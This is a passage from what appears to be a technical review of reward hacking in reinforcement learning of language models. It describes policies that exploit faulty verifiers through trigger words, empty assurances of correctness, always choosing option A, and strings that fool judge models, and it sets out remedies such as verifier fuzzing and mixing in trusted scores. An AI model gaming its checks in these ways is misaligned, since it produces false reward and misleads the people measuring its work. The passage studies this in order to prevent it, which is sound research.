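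Their training experiment is much better evidence. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps and changed only the checker that assigned the reward. One run used the ordinary checker, and the other used the check on the renamed puzzle. Both checkers scored both runs, on a scale up to 10. In the run with the ordinary checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the ordinary score kept rising while the renamed-puzzle score levelled off, leaving them about 3.5 points apart at the end. In the other run, the difference stayed near zero. The ordinary checker therefore caused the divergence in this setup, though the evidence is one pair of runs with one model on one kind of puzzle.

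Renaming catches only shortcuts that depend on names. A policy could describe every eastbound train by the exact colours and shapes of its cars, join the descriptions with "or", and pass both checks. Testing its answer on new trains that follow the same hidden rule would expose this shortcut. Building such a test for other tasks also requires finding a change that makes the suspected shortcut fail but leaves a correct answer correct.

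### When the reference scorer is also wrong

When no exact check exists, the reference grader is usually another language model, and it should see the answer key. On hard MATH problems, Chandak and colleagues measured how well graders agreed with exact rule-based scoring, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 when it judged correctness without the key and 0.98 when it only compared the response with the key. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the key.

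Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula used earlier for verdicts within a group, nine such judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones.

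The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges had made independent errors at the same individual rates, the majority vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, and when they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors independent. Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair, and a panel with one judge per family was worth only 1.9 independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 350 models, also finds highly correlated errors among the larger and more accurate ones, even when their architectures and providers differ.

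Some of Kohli's "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but a panel tested on preference questions with definite answers was also worth about two votes. The correlation may be much lower for comparing a number with an answer key, which is a different task, so the result applies more directly to rubrics. If the correlation were the same, a panel of three like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used would be worth about 1.7 votes.

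Errors shared by the reference and the training verifier make the scorer's part of the gap look too small. Suppose the reference in the invented run also accepts a third of the wrong responses that the training verifier accepts. The measured 0.18 is then two thirds of the true figure, 0.27, and accuracy on the training questions is 0.53, not 0.62.

A fixed scorer's error rates can also change. *Variation in Verification* tested language models that judged solutions without an answer key. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models tend to contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while a stronger model's wrong solution more often carries one early mistake through otherwise consistent reasoning.

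If such a judge accepts 95% of correct solutions and a policy's true accuracy is 40%, the judged accuracy is 57% at the first rejection rate and 88% at the second. The comparison was between different models, not checkpoints of one policy, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet measured this directly in reinforcement learning. Still, the gap is a good reason to estimate the reference's error rates at both step 0 and step 400.

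Finally, a policy can learn responses that fool the reference, even when the reference isn't used for reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained with reasoning judges produced text that also fooled the stronger "gold" judge meant to evaluate them, so re-scoring with the gold judge would have revealed little of the problem. One such policy reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark.

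The remaining option is to have people check responses, which provides the evidence from outside the training loop that Moya and colleagues showed to be necessary. Reading only the responses on which two scorers disagree misses the errors they share, so the sample should include responses that both accept. The invented run has 300 of these. If a person checks 100 of them at random and finds none wrong, probably fewer than 3% of the 300 are wrong, because if 3% were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

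### What to record during a run

Many published runs can't be diagnosed afterwards because the necessary information is missing. Gupta and Joshi propose a list of things to report, and these items bear on the tests above:

| Item to report | Use in diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The verifier's version and extraction settings, with the test's grader listed separately | Repeating both scores on the same responses |
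| False-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own responses, at the start and end of training | Seeing whether the verifier's errors changed |
| An oracle reward beside the training reward | Following the scorer part throughout the run |
| The final checkpoint as well as the best one, and several seeds | Telling a real decline from a lucky peak |
| Results from random rewards and format-only rewards | Finding how much of a gain needs no information about correctness |
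| Tests newer than the model, a check for contamination, and results by category | Judging the held-out score itself |
| Audited answer keys, and the stored verdicts and code | Letting others score the run again |

The list omits the training and test templates, which are needed to measure how much the templates contribute. It also omits how often each answer is correct, which is needed to calculate what always giving the same answer would have scored.

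## What prevents or repairs the divergence?

The right remedy depends on which part of the gap has grown. A more accurate verifier won't stop a policy from favoring option A, and shuffling the answer options won't stop it from exploiting a verifier that accepts empty replies. Researchers have tried most of the remedies below in reinforcement learning of language models, but they have tested verifier fuzzing only on prewritten responses.

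| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing the verifier | exploitable verifier errors | prewritten responses and simple search programs |
| Correcting answer keys | wrong keys | training |
| Shuffling options | skewed answer positions | training |
| Fading out hints | cues in the training prompt | training |
| Varying the prompt template | template dependence | training |
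| Adding a second checker | rejected correct answers | training |
| Retraining the judge on replies that fool it | exploitable judge errors | training, with one policy and judge |
| Mixing in trusted scores | exploitable verifier errors | training, on arithmetic and school mathematics |
| Correcting for known error rates | random verifier errors | training |
| Stopping early | any late decline | training |

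### Fuzzing the verifier

Fuzzing is a software-testing method that feeds a program many deliberately awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers before training starts. A program takes tasks with known answers and generates both right and wrong responses, such as a wrong one that mentions the correct number but ends on another. The verifier under test and a stricter one both score each response. A wrong response that only the tested verifier accepts points to a bug.

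Ray then fixed some deliberately faulty verifiers one check at a time, showing which fixes matter most. An arithmetic verifier that read the first number in a response accepted 83% of wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, and tightening the numerical tolerance cut it to zero. A verifier for Python functions accepted 55% of wrong programs. This fell to 26% when the verifier stopped counting printed text as a result, and to zero when hidden tests were added.

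These zeros cover only the kinds of mistake that the fuzzer generates. A zero can also result from a parsing failure. The library jsonschema accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. Ray also compared Math-Verify with a stricter checker on 100 responses. Math-Verify accepted ten of the 60 wrong responses and the stricter checker accepted none, although it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. Both checkers accepted all 40 correct responses.

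Ray tested the faulty arithmetic verifier with a search program that chose among prewritten responses, instead of training a language model. The program earned an average reward of 0.967, but only 15.4% of its choices passed the strict verifier. A policy may never write those responses. Sampling from the policy before training shows how often it does, as in Zhang's audit of coding tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 leakiest test suites in that study removes about half of the wrongly given reward.

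### Fixing the questions and prompts

Fuzzing assumes the answer key is correct, so it can't find errors in the key. Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions from BIRD, a collection of database-query problems, and found errors in 372. One person proposed a correction, a second verified it, and a third helped settle disagreements. Training on the corrected set instead of the original avoided the 5–12% loss mentioned earlier. Each question takes at least two people to check.

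For multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options breaks the link between an option's position and whether it is correct. The always-A experiment tested this directly by using two training sets that differed only in shuffling. Shuffling also requires updating the answer key to match the new order and rewriting options that refer to others by letter, such as "both A and C".

A classification task has no positions to shuffle, but the training program can weight its updates. Suppose label A is correct for 40% of the examples and three other labels for 20% each. Multiplying updates by 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 on A examples and by 0.25/0.20 = 1.25 on the rest makes the pushes towards and away from A cancel in Ye and colleagues' simplified policy:

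$$0.4\times0.625\,\sigma-0.6\times1.25\,\frac{\sigma}{3}=0$$

Dropping half of the A examples would also balance the labels, but would discard a fifth of the data. In open-ended mathematics, balancing the form of the answers also requires matching the questions for difficulty.

Developers can simply remove a cue such as an answer disguised as a question number. Hints that make hard problems learnable are worth keeping if the training program withdraws them as the policy improves and trains on the correct responses without the hint, as Phan and colleagues did.

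To reduce template dependence, Tang and colleagues draw each training prompt's template at random from a pool of five, so a habit that suits only one template earns less reward. This can lower accuracy on the usual template. On the pathology questions, accuracy on that template was 48.1% after training with one template and 45.8% after training with five, while accuracy on unfamiliar templates rose from 41.4% to 43.2%.

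Their full method adds a reward with three levels: +1 for a correct answer in the requested format, 0 for a wrong answer in that format, and −1 if the extractor finds no answer. Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct, two are wrong but well formatted, and five have no readable answer. The advantages are +2.12, +0.71 and −0.71, respectively. This reward distinguishes format failures from wrong answers, but the update also reinforces the two wrong answers until most rollouts are readable. To distinguish responses at the same reward level, the method uses a separate score from a fixed model that judges whether one text implies another.

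The method also varies the prompt numerically. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. During training, an adversarial program shifts these numbers slightly in a direction meant to make the policy do worse, and a penalty discourages the policy from changing its output in response. The shifted numbers may not match any real wording, so this only approximates unseen templates. Tang and colleagues' comparisons don't show that the three-level reward or the adversarial program is necessary once the templates vary.

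### What a more accurate checker buys

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had two language models regrade 226,000 responses that one such checker had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of them correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. The rejections also removed learning signal. Early in a training run, the checker rejected every rollout for about 50% of questions, while the language models did so for only 35%.

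TinyV is a small language model that reconsiders only the answers that the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi give its effect on accuracy after training, alongside two similar changes:

| Change to a rule-based checker | Gain after training | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| TinyV reconsiders rejected answers | 2.6 to 2.8 points | 6% per step |
| Huang and colleagues' language model reconsiders them | 2.3 points | 25.7% |
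| xVerify replaces Math-Verify | 0.8 points | not given |

The last gain may be small because Math-Verify already judges most mathematical answers correctly. On the stored mathematics responses in *xVerify* (2025), it gave the right verdict 86.7% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the three-billion-parameter version of xVerify. The gap was wider on the full test, at 65.9% to 97.3%, but that test included multiple-choice and classification questions, which Math-Verify handles badly. If most of Math-Verify's remaining errors are rejections of correct answers, they weaken the learning signal without pointing it in the wrong direction, so removing them should help only modestly.

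A second checker that is given only the answers the first one rejected can't remove false positives, and it may add some. Gupta and Joshi note that the false-positive rate of TinyV, one such checker, is unreported. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier, which was used the same way, learned to accept a lone bracket as a correct answer.

### Is a cheap verifier good enough?

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) argue for inexpensive judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with rubrics, using a range of judges, and had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 score the results. Grading with Gemma 4 26B cost 98.8% less than grading with these three, and the policies trained with it scored on average 1 point below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80%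 accuracy cut the grading cost by 99.7% and lowered scores by 2.7 points on average, but by 6.2 points on one set of medical questions.

The comparison is with the best judge the researchers used for training. They trained no policy with the three expensive models, so the effect of not using them is unknown. They also chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing how its policies performed.

The same paper reports a failure that judge accuracy would not have predicted. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the expensive judges about equally well, each with an F1 score of about 0.76. The eight-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma as its judge was among the best, but the policy judged by Qwen3 8B, the same model it started from, ended below its score before training.

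*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, an earlier study by Plesner and colleagues, contains a similar contrast. Besides flipping verdicts at random, they replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass each test. They then used the real tests to score the policies on 90 validation problems.

| Source of reward | Best validation reward | Final validation reward |
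|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| 30-billion-parameter judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Four-billion-parameter judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |

With the smaller judge, training reward kept rising while validation reward fell. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct programs, but a larger share of the programs the smaller one accepted were wrong. Each judge had only one training run and scored only its own policy's programs, so the experiment doesn't show which of the smaller judge's errors caused the drop in validation reward.

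The kind of error the verifier makes again explains why these findings differ from the collapses in earlier sections. A cheap verifier can suffice if it still clearly favours correct responses and the policy can't find a shortcut that earns more reward than trying to solve the problem. A trigger word can provide such a shortcut, while random flips do not. A verifier's price and average accuracy don't show whether a shortcut exists, and a short run may not either, since Huang and colleagues' verifier looked safe for about 450 steps.

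A sensible compromise is to grade with a cheaper model and spend a little of the saving on re-scoring a sample with a more expensive one. At the prices Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues recorded, grading 96,000 medical responses costs about $43 with Gemma 4 26B and $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6. Re-scoring 200 responses at each of ten checkpoints with Claude would add about $266.

If re-scoring exposes an exploit, the team can train the judge to reject it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers searched for short strings that fool a judge, then fine-tuned the judge on them. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during GRPO fell from 655 to 42, and the eight collapses caused by false positives no longer occurred. A new search still found strings that fooled the improved judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. In another study, acceptance of known empty replies fell to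 0.1%, but only on stored responses. Checking answers on a renamed puzzle, as Helff and colleagues did, similarly closes one known loophole.

### Mixing in trusted scores

A scorer that is too slow or expensive to use at every training step may still be practical at some steps. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifiers with an exact one. When they used the exact verifier once every ten steps, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Runs that would have collapsed still did so, slightly more slowly, and preventing the collapse required the exact verifier every second step.

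The plateau is easier to repair because a faulty verifier that accepts nearly every response produces almost no updates. The exact steps then do nearly all the teaching. In a collapse, the faulty steps keep pushing the policy towards the exploit. The model with two behaviours gives a rough threshold. If a share *f* of steps use the exact scorer, an exploit that is never correct but always fools the faulty verifier earns 1 − *f* on average. Honest attempts that succeed with probability *p* overtake it when

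$$p>1-f$$

The threshold is 90% with an exact score every ten steps and 50% with an exact score every two steps. The untrained models solved about a fifth of the sums, so the exploit had much longer to spread when exact scores were infrequent.

In most of these runs, the policy kept using the trigger alongside correct working. The faulty verifier therefore still accepted almost everything at the end, and the protection might not last if the exact scores stopped.

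Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, prevented the divergence with true answers for only a small share of prompts. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K with no answer key. The reward was the log probability that the same model, acting as evaluator, would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but it collapsed in longer training while the reward kept rising. The policy had begun to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion. Averaging four different evaluators didn't prevent this. Showing the evaluator the true answer on 10% of prompts kept accuracy stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

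Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help, because it heavily penalizes low probabilities. Suppose an empty assurance raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 when the evaluator can't see the known answer, but cuts it to 0.001 when it can. The gain is ln(0.99/0.9) = 0.095 and the loss is ln(0.9/0.001) = 6.8. If the evaluator sees answers on 1% of prompts, the average loss of 0.068 offsets most of the average gain of 0.094. At 10%, the average loss is about eight times the average gain. A reward of 0 or 1 has no such large penalty, so answers on 1% of prompts may not be enough with that kind of reward. Gupta and Joshi review a study of training without answer keys in which labeling 20% of problems prevented collapse only when the researchers targeted particular problems instead of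 choosing at random.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a verifier errs at random and its error rates are known, a formula can remove the bias from its rewards. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace the observed reward *r̃* with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, an accepted response gets a reward of 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. The verifier accepts correct responses 90% of the time, so their average reward is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1. It accepts wrong responses 20% of the time, so their average reward is 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0.

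Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore mostly use the version without the division. In that version, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, where J is again 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. This is equivalent to using a higher learning rate (multiplied by 1/J) and a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model (multiplied by J).

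Strengthening the training signal can help when random reward errors have weakened it. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the GSM8K training questions, altered the numbers in half of the correct answers, and measured how often two existing reward models misjudged the resulting answers. One accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones. Correcting its rewards for these error rates raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. The other three combinations of policy and reward model gained 2.3 to 4.5 points, and two programming runs gained 0.1 and 1.5 points. The altered answers may be easier or harder to judge than a policy's own mistakes, so the error rates may be different in training.

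The size of the best gain is also uncertain. In one test with artificial errors, the corrected run reached 71.0%, while a run without errors reached only 65.7%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction has a regularizing effect. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain this result, and it could account for much of the 6.7-point gain.

Multiplying every advantage by the same positive number doesn't change which responses an update favours, so the correction can't stop an exploit. It can't repair wrong answer keys either. Gupta and Joshi also describe a related correction that needs only the false-negative rate, which raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 in earlier work where rejections depended on format. Zhu and Kang tested this related correction after replacing half of the answer keys with the model's own wrong answers, and they gave it the true error rates. It brought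 no consistent improvement over GRPO, and all five modified training methods they tried stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points behind GRPO with clean keys.

The errors are concentrated on the questions with wrong keys, so an average error rate doesn't describe them. Correcting for them question by question would require knowing which keys are wrong, and anyone who knows that can fix or remove those keys. The problem isn't visible in the reward curve. When every key was one of the model's own errors, average reward was 149% higher than with clean keys, despite the loss of accuracy described earlier.

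### Stopping early and starting again

Early stopping keeps the checkpoint with the best score from a reference scorer instead of the last one. In the run with the four-billion-parameter judge, it would have kept the checkpoint from step 39, which had a validation reward of 0.704, compared with 0.652 for the last checkpoint. That avoids the late decline but preserves only about half the improvement that real tests produced. The judge's errors had already limited what the policy learned, and continuing from the saved checkpoint with the same judge would expose the policy to the same errors. Rentschler and Roberts likewise found that early stopping could avoid the collapse without fixing the weakness that caused it.

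Because single scores are noisy, a team should wait for several low evaluations before stopping training, and confirm the chosen checkpoint on questions that weren't used to choose it. A reference that misses the same errors as the verifier may never show a decline.

Whether further training with clean rewards can repair the policy depends on how often it still produces correct answers. After Egashira and colleagues' "Certainly" run, the policy produced at least one correct answer in 16 attempts for 90% of the sums. In a batch of 64 questions with 16 rollouts each, about 58 groups would contain a correct response for GRPO to reinforce. After the "python" run, the policy did so for only 4% of the sums, which corresponds to fewer than three groups, so it would learn very little from clean rewards at first. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse is then the better choice. Supervised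 fine-tuning on correct solutions is another option, since it doesn't depend on the policy finding them.

Accuracy can also recover while the habit persists elsewhere, as it did in some of the always-A models' answers outside mathematics. Training another model on the diverged policy's old responses is also a risk. Gupta and Joshi describe fine-tuning six models on data in which only 1.2% of examples contained an exploit. Two of the six began exploiting the verifier within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Filtering the examples by true reward instead of the faulty verifier's reward removed the inherited behaviour.
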